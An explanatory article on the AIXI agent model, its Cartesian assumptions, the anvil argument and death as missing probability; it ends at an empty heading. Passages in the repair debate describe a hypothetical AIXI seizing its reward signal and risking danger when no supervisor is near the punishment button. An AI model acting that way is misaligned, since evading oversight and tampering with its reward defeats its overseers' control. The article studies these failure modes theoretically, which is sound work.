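# Agent models that stand outside their world and cannot represent their own corruption

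## How AIXI is defined and what it assumes about itself

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that observes its surroundings, forms beliefs about them and picks actions in pursuit of a goal. Most such models put the agent outside the world it acts on. The agent receives information through one channel and acts through another, and nothing in the world can change how it remembers, reasons or computes. Such agents are called *Cartesian*, after Descartes's division between mind and matter. An *embedded* agent is part of its environment, and the environment can change the agent's parts. Every animal and running computer is embedded, so the Cartesian model is a simplification, though it is harmless for many purposes.

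*Corruption* here means any change or fault in an agent's sensors, actuators, memory, program or processor that the agent did not choose through its decision rule. An agent has *self-doubt* if it assigns positive probability to a fault in its memory, program or calculation. A Cartesian agent, which is modelled as standing outside its world, can doubt nearly everything about that world and still have no way to express self-doubt, because its formalism may contain no hypothesis that the agent itself is faulty. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

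### The loop of actions and percepts

AIXI interacts with its environment in a loop, much as someone playing a video game presses a button, sees the new screen and any points scored, and then presses another button. At step $t$ the agent sends an *action* $a_t$, and the environment returns a *percept* $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ (the screen) and a reward $r_t$ (the points just scored). The *history* before step $t$, written $h_{<t}$, is the full sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that maps each history to an action. An *environment* $\nu$ (the Greek letter nu) gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. These probabilities can depend on anything that has already happened, but not on future actions.

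The *hypothesis class* is the set of environments that the agent considers possible, which for the player means every game that might be in the console. AIXI's class contains every *computable* environment, meaning any that a computer program could run. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) describes such an environment as something that takes in an action and outputs a perception.

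*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two interacting Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes). They share one tape for actions and one for percepts, and each has a private work tape that the other can neither read nor write. The agent's private tape is the Cartesian assumption in its simplest form, since the environment can send the agent any symbols but cannot alter that tape.

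AIXI conditions on the whole history and has no separate notion of a "state". Many learning algorithms instead keep only a short summary of the past, such as the position of the pieces on a board. Because AIXI uses the whole history, no situation ever comes up twice, and everything it knows about its particular world comes from that one record.

### Building the agent

If the player already knew which game was running, the problem would be pure planning: look ahead through the possible button presses and screens, and choose the press that leads to the most points on average. AIXI does not know the game. It starts with a prior weight for every environment in its class,

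$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A game with a shortest program of 100 bits gets weight $2^{-100}$, and a game that needs 101 bits gets half as much. The weights of all environments together add up to no more than one. Hutter traces the idea to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the facts, so no computable environment gets zero. Ockham preferred the simple theory, so short programs get more. Ray Solomonoff had combined the two in the 1960s for the passive task of predicting a sequence, and Hutter's contribution was to add actions and rewards.

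The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the prior does too. Changing the language multiplies the weights by at most a fixed factor, which theorists usually ignore. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that the choice of language may be more than a minor problem in practice.

Learning is Bayes' rule. After the history $h_{<t}$, the weight of environment $\nu$ becomes

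$$w_\nu(h_{<t})=\frac{w_\nu\cdot\nu(\text{percepts so far}\mid\text{actions so far})}{\sum_{\rho}w_\rho\cdot\rho(\text{percepts so far}\mid\text{actions so far})}.$$

The numerator multiplies the prior weight of $\nu$ by the probability that $\nu$ gave to the percepts that actually came, given the actions the agent took. The denominator adds up the same product for every environment $\rho$ (rho) in the class, and it serves to rescale. Environments that predicted the percepts well gain weight, and environments that ruled them out drop to zero. Averaging the environments' predictions with these updated weights gives $\xi$ (xi), AIXI's working picture of the world:

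$$\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

Some programs in the class read an action and then compute forever without printing another percept. AIXI keeps these programs because identifying them all would require solving the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes). The probabilities of the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than one. A function with this property is a *semimeasure*. Formally, $\nu(x)\ge\sum_y \nu(xy)$, which means the probability that a sequence begins with $x$ is at least the total probability of all its one-symbol continuations. If a game has a one in ten chance of freezing at the next press, the probabilities of the possible next screens add up to 0.9. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that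 the sequence ends there. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret it as the probability that the agent dies.

What remains is the choice of action. The value of a policy $\pi$ after history $h_{<t}$ is its expected future reward, with later rewards discounted:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\left[\frac{\gamma_t r_t+\gamma_{t+1}r_{t+1}+\gamma_{t+2}r_{t+2}+\dots}{\gamma_t+\gamma_{t+1}+\gamma_{t+2}+\dots}\ \middle|\ h_{<t}\right].$$

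AIXI takes the action that the highest-valued policy prescribes:

$$a_t=\pi^{*}(h_{<t}),\qquad \pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over every run of percepts that might follow the history, with each run weighted by its probability under $\xi$ when $\pi$ picks the actions. A run that breaks off adds no further reward. The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and the discount $\gamma_t$ (gamma) sets how much it counts. The denominator is the sum of the discounts from step $t$ onward, and dividing by it keeps the value on the same scale as a single reward. The operator $\arg\max$ picks out the policy with the largest value.

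Hutter also gives a one-line version for an agent with a fixed last step $m$ and no discounting, and this is the form most people have seen. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it as

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $k$ is the current step, $U$ is a universal computer, $q$ is a program for it and $\ell(q)$ is the length of that program. The last sum runs over the programs that print exactly the given percepts when fed the actions. The agent learns by elimination, because this sum excludes any program that would have printed a different past. The alternating maxima and sums are the look-ahead, in which the agent picks the best action at each step, averaging over the environment's possible replies, until the end of its life.

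A few results support calling this agent ideal. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's predictions along its actual history converge to the true probabilities. By construction, no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. Hutter also proves that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but he acknowledges that no agent can guarantee near-optimal reward in all of them. The convergence result requires the problem to be *realizable*, meaning that the hypothesis class contains the process generating the percepts.

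### One update by hand

In a simplified example, the class contains only two games, each with a left and a right button and a score of 0 or 1 per press. In game A, left always scores 1 and right always scores 0. In game B, a fair coin decides the score regardless of the button. If A took three bits to write down and B took two, their prior weights would be 1/8 and 1/4. An AIXI-style agent presses left from the start, since left is better in A and no worse in B. In this example, it scores 1 on each of its first three presses.

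| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before play | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| After step 1 (left, 1) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| After step 2 (left, 1) | 1/8 | 1/16 | 2/3 |
| After step 3 (left, 1) | 1/8 | 1/32 | 4/5 |

Game A predicted each score with certainty, so its weight stays the same. Game B gave each score probability 1/2, so its weight halves at each step. The last column divides A's weight by the total. After three steps, the agent calculates that pressing left will score with probability 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.9 and pressing right with probability 0.1, so it presses left again.

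If the fourth press of left scores 0, Game A's weight falls to zero and stays there, because Game A ruled out that result. The full AIXI's class also contains a somewhat longer program in which left scores except when the button sticks, and that program keeps a nonzero weight. It is a hypothesis about a broken actuator, and AIXI can represent it because the button is part of the environment rather than the agent.

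Suppose instead that the second press really scored 0, and that a stray fault afterwards flipped the stored 0 to a 1. The table comes out as before, with Game A at 4/5, although the true record would have eliminated it. No term in the calculation represents the possibility that the record is wrong. The full AIXI can approximate this possibility with the hypothesis that the game scored 0 but the screen showed 1. That may work just as well for predicting the next screen, but it does not help with planning, because the look-ahead assumes that a percept received tomorrow will still be in the history, unaltered, the day after.

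### Five parts that can fail

The same exercise works for each part of the agent.

| Part | Where it appears in the formula | Can AIXI state the fault as a hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Inside $\nu$, which produces $e_t$ | Yes, if a program can simulate the fault |
| Actuators | Inside $\nu$, which receives $a_t$ | Yes, on the same condition |
| Memory | As $h_{<t}$, to the right of the conditioning bar | No, except disguised as a sensor or actuator fault |
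| Program | As the formula itself: the prior, the sums, the $\arg\max$ | No |
| Processor | Nowhere | No |

AIXI can model faulty sensors and actuators because its definition places them in the environment, outside the agent. A cracked camera lens, for example, is part of the world that produces AIXI's percepts. But AIXI cannot represent the possibility that the symbol it sent was not $a_t$ or that the symbol it received was not $e_t$.

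Memory is different because the agent conditions on its history $h_{<t}$, and what it conditions on has no probability of its own. Hutter lists "perfect memory" as one of AIXI's strengths, since it stores its entire interaction history.

AIXI's formula defines its program but does not represent that program as part of the world. The formula includes a policy, $\pi$, but AIXI chooses it and holds no beliefs about it. When planning, AIXI assumes that its later self will go on maximising the same quantity. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) treat AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment overwrites it. It is easy to write a program for an environment that ignores the agent's actions from some date on, but the formula contains nothing that an environment could alter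 to change which actions the agent *computes*.

AIXI's formula defines the best action but not how to compute it, so it contains no intermediate results that a processor could get wrong. This was deliberate, since Hutter counts the separation of learning efficiency from computing time among the theory's key insights.

Hutter's 2003 exposition considers a robot whose parts wear out. A malfunctioning robot does its task badly and gets less reward, so a reward maximiser has reason to keep itself in repair. A flat battery is a harder case, because the robot may work perfectly until it stops, when it is too late to learn from the mistake. Hutter concludes that such a robot needs some built-in survival skills. In both cases the damage reaches the agent as a change in its rewards. The robot can learn that neglecting its body lowers its reward, but it learns this with a calculation that never goes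 wrong. The anvil argument, an objection about an AIXI agent that destroys its own computer, starts from the omission of errors in this calculation.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the two kinds of agent through two characters. One of them, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, and he is smart enough to hold in his head, in full detail, every game he might be playing. Because he is outside the game, he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as an unchanging thing with no parts.

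Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Because she is smaller than that world, she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, and ordinary Bayesian elimination needs such hypotheses to start from. Her decision is itself a fact about the world, which makes it unclear what "the result if she had chosen otherwise" means. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can study and improve herself, but she also has to worry about threats from within herself.

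AIXI describes an agent like Alexei, who stands outside his world. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", and Meulemans and colleagues call them "decoupled"; both words mean Cartesian. AIXI is also *uncomputable*: no program carries out its calculation exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment runs into the halting problem, and so does averaging over all environments. Hutter described AIXI as computable in the limit, meaning that a program could print a series of guesses that settles on the right action without ever signalling that it has settled. Wyeth and Hutter cite later work suggesting that exact AIXI may be even harder to compute. Either way, the environments in AIXI's class are all computable, so none of them can contain AIXI itself.

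Defenders can fairly answer that AIXI is an ideal, which can be useful despite what it leaves out, and that nobody proposed it as a design to build. Hutter presents it as a "gold standard" for practical programs. Genewein and colleagues still use it in 2026 as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, though they list among its shortcomings that it cannot consider itself embedded in its environment. Demski and Garrabrant admit to using it as a bit of a foil, and say they would like to understand Emmy, their example of an embedded agent, as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei, their example of an agent outside its environment.

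AIXI is uncomputable, but fixing that does not put the agent into its world. Hutter's cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs up to a length $l$ and a running time $t$, and needs on the order of $t\cdot2^{l}$ computing time per step. A more practical approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, runs on an ordinary computer and learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. Both keep AIXI's loop between agent and environment. MC-AIXI-CTW models the game but not the machine it runs on, so if a bit flip in that machine's memory altered the agent's record, the next update would use the altered record as if it were correct.

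## The anvil argument about AIXI and the replies to it

A heavy enough blow would destroy the computer inside a robot running AIXI. According to the anvil argument, the robot might still drop an anvil on its own head as an experiment, because none of its hypotheses describe its reasoning as something an anvil can stop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, made the argument in a blog comment that Fox's *Anvil Problem* dates to 15 March 2008. He claimed that AIXI and AIXI*tl* would both eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads" to find out the result, since neither can represent an outside event changing how it computes. He added that AIXI's mathematics assumes an agent can always recover whatever it loses. Some critics think this second complaint, about irreversible mistakes, explains the anvil story on its own.

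Yampolskiy and Fox make the point more soberly in a 2012 book chapter, which Fox quotes. They say that any real AI has a body that can break and a program that can misbehave because of bugs or outside changes, and that AIXI's formalism leaves all of this out.

### Bensinger's version, premise by premise

Rob Bensinger gave the argument its fullest form in 2014. He first set it out in an essay on Solomonoff induction, the predicting half of AIXI, and then defended it in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Bensinger does not object to AIXI's being uncomputable. He thinks it would go wrong even on a magic computer that could run it. His argument has five steps:

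1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that reads actions and prints percepts.
2. One fixed rule links a program to AIXI's experience: AIXI receives whatever the program prints. It cannot ask whether its experience depends instead on the state of some particular chip in the world that the program simulates.
3. No hypothesis therefore places AIXI's own reasoning inside the world. Exact AIXI, being uncomputable, could not appear there anyway. AIXI*tl* is computable, but it is longer than the programs it considers.
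4. Among the programs that fit the past, those that go on printing percepts after the anvil lands are simpler than those that stop. AIXI has never experienced a stop, so it has no evidence that could favour the longer programs.
5. AIXI therefore expects more percepts and rewards after the anvil lands. If its hypotheses promise enough reward, it drops the anvil to find out.

The first three steps follow from AIXI's definition, and the dispute is mostly about the other two. Bensinger originally claimed that a standard Solomonoff inductor has no hypotheses in which the data end. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* corrected him, pointing out that some programs loop forever without printing anything more, and that these account for the missing probability in a semimeasure. Bensinger also claimed that such programs are longer than their rivals, but this would only give them a lower prior weight.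 A program ten bits longer than its rival gets about a thousandth of the rival's weight, which is small but not negligible when all future reward is at stake.

Three AIXI researchers sent Bensinger comments on his essays, and he published them without naming the researchers. One estimated that AIXI assigns a prior probability of roughly $2^{-K(t)}$ to dying at step $t$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $t$. This researcher thought the right experience could push the probability arbitrarily close to 1, and said this was worth formally proving or disproving. Martin, Everitt and Hutter later proved theorems on the question.

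A small calculation shows how much the fifth step depends on the fourth. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the robot earns 1/2 per step in its laboratory. It considers three possible results of dropping the anvil: rewards stay at 1/2, rise to 1 for good, or fall to 0 for good. If it gives these the probabilities $p_{\text{same}}$, $p_{\text{up}}$ and $p_{\text{zero}}$, which add up to 1, then dropping the anvil is worth

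$$\tfrac12\,p_{\text{same}}+p_{\text{up}}$$

per step, against 1/2 for leaving it alone. The first figure is larger exactly when $p_{\text{up}}>p_{\text{zero}}$. So the robot does not need to understand death in order to leave the anvil where it is. It only has to think that a permanent zero is more likely than a permanent windfall.

Nobody knows which of these an untrained AIXI would consider more likely. When Xia asks what AIXI would expect to see after the blow, Rob admits that it is hard to say. AIXI might expect the laboratory to carry on as before, or expect a better view once the camera lens is out of the way. This shows that AIXI *might* drop the anvil, but not that it *will* at some point, as Yudkowsky claims. AIXI experiments only when doing so has the highest expected reward, so it does not try everything once, and another of the three researchers pointed out that AIXI and similar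 Bayesian agents eventually stop exploring. Wyeth, who wrote the 2025 paper on embeddedness failures with Hutter, similarly argues that we cannot assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, but that this does not prove it would destroy itself.

Bensinger treats the anvil as one of three symptoms. He also expects AIXI to seize control of its reward signal once it understands the circuitry, and to neglect hardware upgrades because it does not recognize that the hardware does its thinking. Seizing the reward signal is a problem for AIXI's users but a success by AIXI's own standard. Dropping the anvil on itself would be a mistake even by that standard, since a crushed robot collects no reward.

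### Which faults AIXI can state

An anvil destroys the sensors, actuators, memory, program and processor all at once, so imagining damage to each part separately is a better test of what AIXI can represent about that part.

Sensor faults are the easy case for AIXI because the sensors are already part of the environment. A few extra lines in an environment's program can blur the image or black out its left half, and AIXI will come to assign a high probability to this longer program if the program predicts well.

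Actuator faults work the same way at the other end. One of the three researchers gave the example of an environment that changes after step 718, so that choosing one action has the effect of another. Suppose the two actions are "raise left arm" and "raise right arm". If $\nu$ is the environment without the fault, the one with the fault is

$$\nu_\sigma(e_t\mid a_1e_1\dots a_t)=\nu\big(e_t\mid \sigma_1(a_1)\,e_1\dots\sigma_t(a_t)\big),$$

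where $\sigma_i$ leaves the action alone up to step 718 and swaps left and right afterwards. AIXI chooses "left", sees the right arm go up and gives more weight to $\nu_\sigma$. Describing $\nu_\sigma$ takes only a little more code than describing $\nu$.

This works only if the history holds the action that AIXI *intended*. Suppose the fault occurs earlier, between AIXI's calculation and its record. AIXI computes "left", the history stores "right", and the right arm goes up. The record and the camera agree, so nothing looks wrong. AIXI's hypotheses assign probabilities to percepts but not to actions, so it cannot treat an out-of-character action in its record as evidence of a fault. Wyeth later proposed a version of AIXI that recomputes what it would have done, partly to get around this.

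With memory the difficulty is worse. An agent that could doubt its record would have to consider the different histories that might lie behind it. If $\tilde h$ is the stored record and $h$ stands for a history that may really have happened, its belief in environment $\nu$ would be

$$P(\nu\mid\tilde h)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\tilde h)\,w_\nu(h),$$

assuming that the chance of a memory fault does not itself depend on which environment is real. The weight $w_\nu(h)$ is AIXI's ordinary posterior. AIXI's own rule is the special case in which $P(h\mid\tilde h)$ equals 1 for the history that matches the record and 0 for every other. No evidence can change this, because new evidence reaches AIXI only as a further entry in the same record.

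Xia suggests giving AIXI*tl* a scanner that reports the states of its transistors as percepts, so that it can learn about its own memory. Bensinger replies that AIXI could learn to predict the scanner perfectly and still be certain that damage to its body will never corrupt its memories. In the earlier example, a stray fault flips a stored score from 0 to 1. Suppose that a separate paper log still shows 0. AIXI can believe that the log is wrong, or that its sensors once misled it, but not that its memory changed afterwards. It keeps only programs that gave some probability to the record as it now stands, so none of the remaining programs can represent the record as false.

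AIXI's hypotheses don't represent its program or processor either, but they can imitate some failures of both. For example, an environment could ignore AIXI's actions from some step onward and move the robot's limbs according to a different program. This would produce the same percepts and rewards as overwriting AIXI's own program. AIXI would be wrong about the cause, since it would model itself as still choosing well while the world ignored its choices. But it would predict the right rewards and so avoid whatever triggers the change. The imitation is exact only when the replacement program is computable.

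Improvements to the agent are harder to imitate than damage. Exact AIXI would gain nothing from a better processor, since by definition it already makes the best choice under its own prior. An approximation such as AIXI*tl* could benefit from one, but only by taking better actions than it can now work out, and a program that produces such actions may be too long for it to consider.

A fault still to come is therefore a different matter from a fault that has already happened.

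| Part | Fault still to come | Fault that has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | AIXI can state it | AIXI can state it |
| Actuators | AIXI can state it | AIXI can state it if the record holds the intended action |
| Memory | AIXI can imitate its effect on later rewards | AIXI cannot state it |
| Program | AIXI can imitate its effect on later rewards | AIXI cannot state it |
| Processor | AIXI can imitate its effect on later rewards | AIXI cannot state it |

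The crudest imitation is an environment in which no action earns any reward after a certain event. One of the three researchers argued that for AIXI there is no real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving "black" forever with a fixed reward. This is correct for planning if the fixed reward equals the value the agent would assign to an ended history, which is zero in the formula given earlier. The damage from an anvil about to fall is still in the future, so AIXI can at least represent the reward it would lose. It cannot do the same for the flipped score, so the flipped score is the better example of what a Cartesian agent cannot represent.

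### Attempts to repair AIXI

In much of Bensinger's dialogue, Xia proposes repairs and Rob rejects them. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter suggests that a human should watch AIXI and press a reward or punishment button. Xia argues that if the human lowers the reward a little as AIXI starts to lift the anvil, AIXI will learn to stay away from it without knowing what damage is. Rob replies that this is fine for a robot that can avoid cliffs, but not for one that rescues mountain climbers. That robot has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement destroys it before punishment can teach it anything.

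Rob also doubts that AIXI would learn the intended lesson. It would learn to avoid the dangers its programmers recognise as deadly, but not the exotic ones they would miss. It might decide that a brief punishment is worth accepting for the large reward that could be at the bottom of the cliff. It would also learn that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, so it would have reason to try the cliff when nobody was around. Xia suggests making the punishments larger. Rob answers that they might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could ever earn, in which case avoiding them could dominate everything it did.

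In the longer version of the dialogue, Xia makes the good retort that Solomonoff inductors generalise extremely well, so after eight deadly things that hurt as they draw near, AIXI will recognise the ninth. But Rob seems to be right about this repair, because a good learner would also pick up the connection between the punishment and the person with the button.

Rob is less convincing about supervised tampering. Xia proposes a long training period in which engineers make small, safe changes to the hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that AIXI sees its right arm slow down. Rob repeats his points about programmers and punishments, but the arm slows whether or not a supervisor is present or approves. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* imagined AIXI discovering a large computer whose outputs always match its own, altering it slightly when it was harmless to do so, and concluding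 that this computer moves the robot. Another commenter imagined an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places. Whenever one breaks, AIXI can no longer see or act there, and it would need only ordinary extrapolation to expect the same of the last machine.

Bensinger's best answer is an analogy with people who believe in an afterlife. They accept that damage to part of the brain harms the mind, but still expect the death of the whole brain to free it. AIXI could interpret its own evidence in the same way. However, a program in which losing any machine but the last does harm, and losing the last restores everything, seems to need an extra rule, and AIXI's prior penalises extra rules. Tampering looks like the most promising of Xia's repairs, as long as AIXI's record contains the actions it intended, so that the tampering is visible.

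Xia next proposes a special symbol for death. Programs could print 0, 1 or 2, with 2 meaning death, and the designers would delete every program that prints anything else after a 2. Rob replies that this lets programs express death but doesn't make it probable, because the simplest program that fits a lifetime of 0s and 1s never includes an unused rule for printing 2s. He asks the reader to imagine a morning of bizarre toaster accidents and then judge how likely the next attempt to make toast is to end the universe. Xia points out that a sequence such as 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 does suggest 2, followed by 0s forever. Rob concedes this case but denies that the robot's life up to the cliff edge would look like that, since in its experience bad stretches have always ended. This is a fair reply about a robot with no relevant training, but it doesn't address a robot that has watched its own parts fail.

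Xia also makes a weaker proposal based on the simplest version of AIXI, which counts rewards only up to a fixed last step. Xia suggests that not caring about anything after that step is equivalent to being dead. Rob answers that the programmer sets this horizon in advance, but an anvil can fall at any time. One of the three researchers added that the fixed horizon is only a teaching device and the full AIXI discounts later rewards instead.

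Xia also suggests deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards follow a sign of imminent death, but someone would have to list in advance what a webcam might show just before each possible death. A stranger suggestion is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it fears returning there when its body breaks. Rob expects that such a large false belief would distort AIXI's other beliefs, or that AIXI would eventually discover that it was false.

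Xia's most interesting proposal leaves AIXI unchanged. AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable way of predicting, including the one used by a reasoner who knows it lives in a physical body. If such a reasoner predicts better, AIXI will come to rely on it. Rob replies that it would first have to predict *percepts* better than all its rivals. He claims that for each program that models the robot's body, there is a simpler one that agrees with it about everything so far and then predicts something absurd after the anvil. He gives no proof, and critics find the claim implausible. One wrote that the shortest programs to survive a rich training period should be those that describe the world as it is, including brains and computers. If so, AIXI would expect the crash for the same reason people do. It still could not apply that lesson to a record that had already changed, because even the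 best of these programs has to account for the record as it stands.

*Failures of an Embodied AIXI* considers a more drastic repair, connecting AIXI*tl*'s output to its own source code so that the agent could rewrite itself. The paper points out that the resulting formalism would no longer be AIXI*tl*. A commenter replied that it would still be AIXI*tl* for the first step, and would then very probably replace itself with something useless, since it would know nothing yet about self-modification. The commenter added that the same is true of any agent that starts without detailed knowledge of its surroundings.

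### Mistakes that no learner can undo

That last remark is the most common objection to the anvil argument. A learner that works by trial and error needs to survive its errors. Many of the guarantees for learning agents assume that the environment is *ergodic*, which roughly means that an agent can always recover from what it has done. The real world is not ergodic, and a learner that does not yet know what anvils do can kill itself with one, whether or not it has an accurate model of its own computer. On this view the remedy is prior knowledge or supervision, and the Cartesian assumption has little to do with the problem. Hutter's robot with the flat battery, which needs some built-in survival skills, is an early example. A parent commenting on *The Problem with AIXI* remarked that their children would long ago have maimed or killed themselves without precautions and constant watching.

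Bensinger replies that people predict their own deaths without having died before, and that instinct only partly explains this. We watch others die, suffer brain damage or take drugs, and we conclude that the same would happen to us because we are the same sort of thing. AIXI can predict other people's behaviour as well as anyone can, but it has no hypothesis that it is one of them. A critic proposed testing this by putting several copies of AIXI*tl* in a room with mirrors, letting each read the others' percepts through a cable, and dropping an anvil on one of them. The survivors would read garbage from the crushed machine, and might work out that the simplest explanation of all the percept streams, including their own, is that the same kind of machine produces each one. Nobody has shown whether they would. If they did, they would have made the inference that Bensinger thinks they cannot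 make, at least about future percepts.

The objection about irreversible mistakes succeeds against the anvil story, because an embedded agent with a perfect model of its own hardware but no knowledge of anvils could make the same error. The objection does not resolve AIXI's problem with memory, which more experience would not fix. Even after surviving a million memory faults, AIXI would still treat its record as exact.

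### Human dualists and pain

Wyeth reports that Hutter has always insisted in their conversations that AIXI would not drop the anvil, because Cartesian dualism causes humans little trouble. For much of history people believed in an immaterial soul, and despite this false theory of the mind they still avoided cliffs and mostly had little trouble.

Readers of Wyeth's account objected that those people, unlike AIXI, felt pain when they were injured, so they learned to protect their bodies whatever they believed about their souls. Another reader used this point against Bensinger's argument that some better way of reasoning must exist because humans do not drop anvils on their heads. Some people who cannot feel pain do similar things, such as poking themselves in the eye until they go blind, jumping off roofs to impress their friends, or walking on an injured foot until it needs amputation. If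 humans need pain to stay alive, their survival is poor evidence that they have solved the problem by reasoning.

Wyeth answered that engineers could give AIXI an equivalent of pain by lowering its reward whenever its body is at risk. They would not need to explain its body to AIXI, because it could receive the signals long before it understood them, as an infant does. This is Xia's punishment button without a person to press it. It avoids one of Rob's objections, because a pain sensor in the robot's arm works when nobody is watching. But it would not warn AIXI of dangers that kill it without causing pain first.

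A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed the problem with Hutter roughly summarized how he thinks AIXI would learn about itself. It would watch itself act through its own camera, much as people see their own hands when they write. From this it would learn how its hardware works, except possibly for the components that compute and record its actions. That model may well be enough to keep the robot away from anvils. But those components include part of the memory and the processor, where a fault can change what AIXI remembers or does without AIXI suspecting it.

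## Death as missing probability in AIXI's predictions

When an anvil destroys the whole machine, the agent receives no further percept. AIXI's formalism can represent that event with the probability that a semimeasure leaves unassigned, although nobody designed this gap to model death. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) suggested that the missing probability could mean either that the environment ends or that the agent dies. Martin and colleagues adopted the second interpretation and proved several theorems about it.

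### Two definitions of death

Martin and colleagues define the probability of death at step $t$ as the probability that an environment $\nu$ leaves unassigned:

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

A policy can pick an action only after a history that ends in a percept, so without $e_t$ the loop stops. The result is the same for the agent whether the world ended or only the robot did.

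The other definition treats death as a state the agent can never leave, in which every action yields the same "death percept". By Theorem 5 in the paper, the two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward, provided the death percept has zero reward.

The proof starts with an environment $\mu$ (mu) that has some missing probability and constructs a second environment, $\mu'$, with one extra percept that carries reward 0. Ordinary percepts keep their probabilities, and the extra percept gets the missing probability, so the probabilities in $\mu'$ add up to one. Once the extra percept appears, it repeats forever.

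The value of a policy is a sum over future steps and over the possible runs of percepts up to each step. Each term is the product of a discount, a reward and a probability. Runs without the death percept contribute the same terms in both environments. Runs with the death percept exist only in $\mu'$, and they add nothing to the sum because the reward is zero once the agent dies. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, so the best policy is also the same. An agent that uses semimeasures behaves as if death had a reward of zero, even though its definition doesn't specify that reward.

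The proof depends on whether the value formula counts rewards earned before the environment ends. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that Hutter's older formula for an infinite future counted only the rewards in histories that never end. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever without further reward. The older formula gives the first action a value of zero, so the agent takes the second. The newer formula, which Martin and colleagues use, counts the reward of 1, so the agent takes the first.

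### How the reward range changes the agent's choice

Whether zero is a good or bad outcome depends on the alternatives. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its true environment, and they assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value. If rewards are never negative, that action's value must be positive, so the agent avoids any action that means certain, immediate death (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, zero is better than anything the agent can get by living, so it takes a fatal action whenever it can (Theorem 8).

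Suppose a robot on a ledge earns a reward of 0.6 per step by staying there, while jumping means certain death. Jumping is worth 0, so the robot stays. Its engineers then subtract 1 from every reward, which moves the range from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,0]$. Staying now earns −0.4 per step, but jumping is still worth 0, so the robot jumps.

Adding a constant to every reward normally has no effect on what an agent does. If the probabilities add up to one, adding $d$ to each reward adds $d$ to the value of every policy. If some probability is missing, the agent collects the extra $d$ only while it is alive, so a positive $d$ favours policies that keep it alive longer and a negative $d$ favours policies that lead to an earlier death.

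Subtracting a constant from every reward can change the agent's choice even when all the rewards stay positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a one in two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 has a value of 1, and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. Subtracting 3/4 from both rewards reduces them to 1/4 and 5/4. The values then become 1/4 and 5/12, so the agent switches to action 2. Theorem 7 does not rule this out, since it covers only cases where death is certain.

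A designer can remove the effect by adding an explicit death percept and shifting its reward along with the others. Martin and colleagues suggest that the effect might be useful as a "tripwire". An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, rather than improving itself toward superintelligence. The designers would not have to specify a forbidden act, which a clever agent might find a way around. Martin and colleagues call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

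This proposal is also hard to apply to AIXI because Theorem 8 concerns an agent that knows which actions are fatal. AIXI is never certain of this, since its hypothesis class always contains programs that continue after any action. If AIXI tried to destroy itself and failed, it would treat its survival as evidence that the method was less deadly than it had thought.

### Why AIXI's estimate of its risk falls

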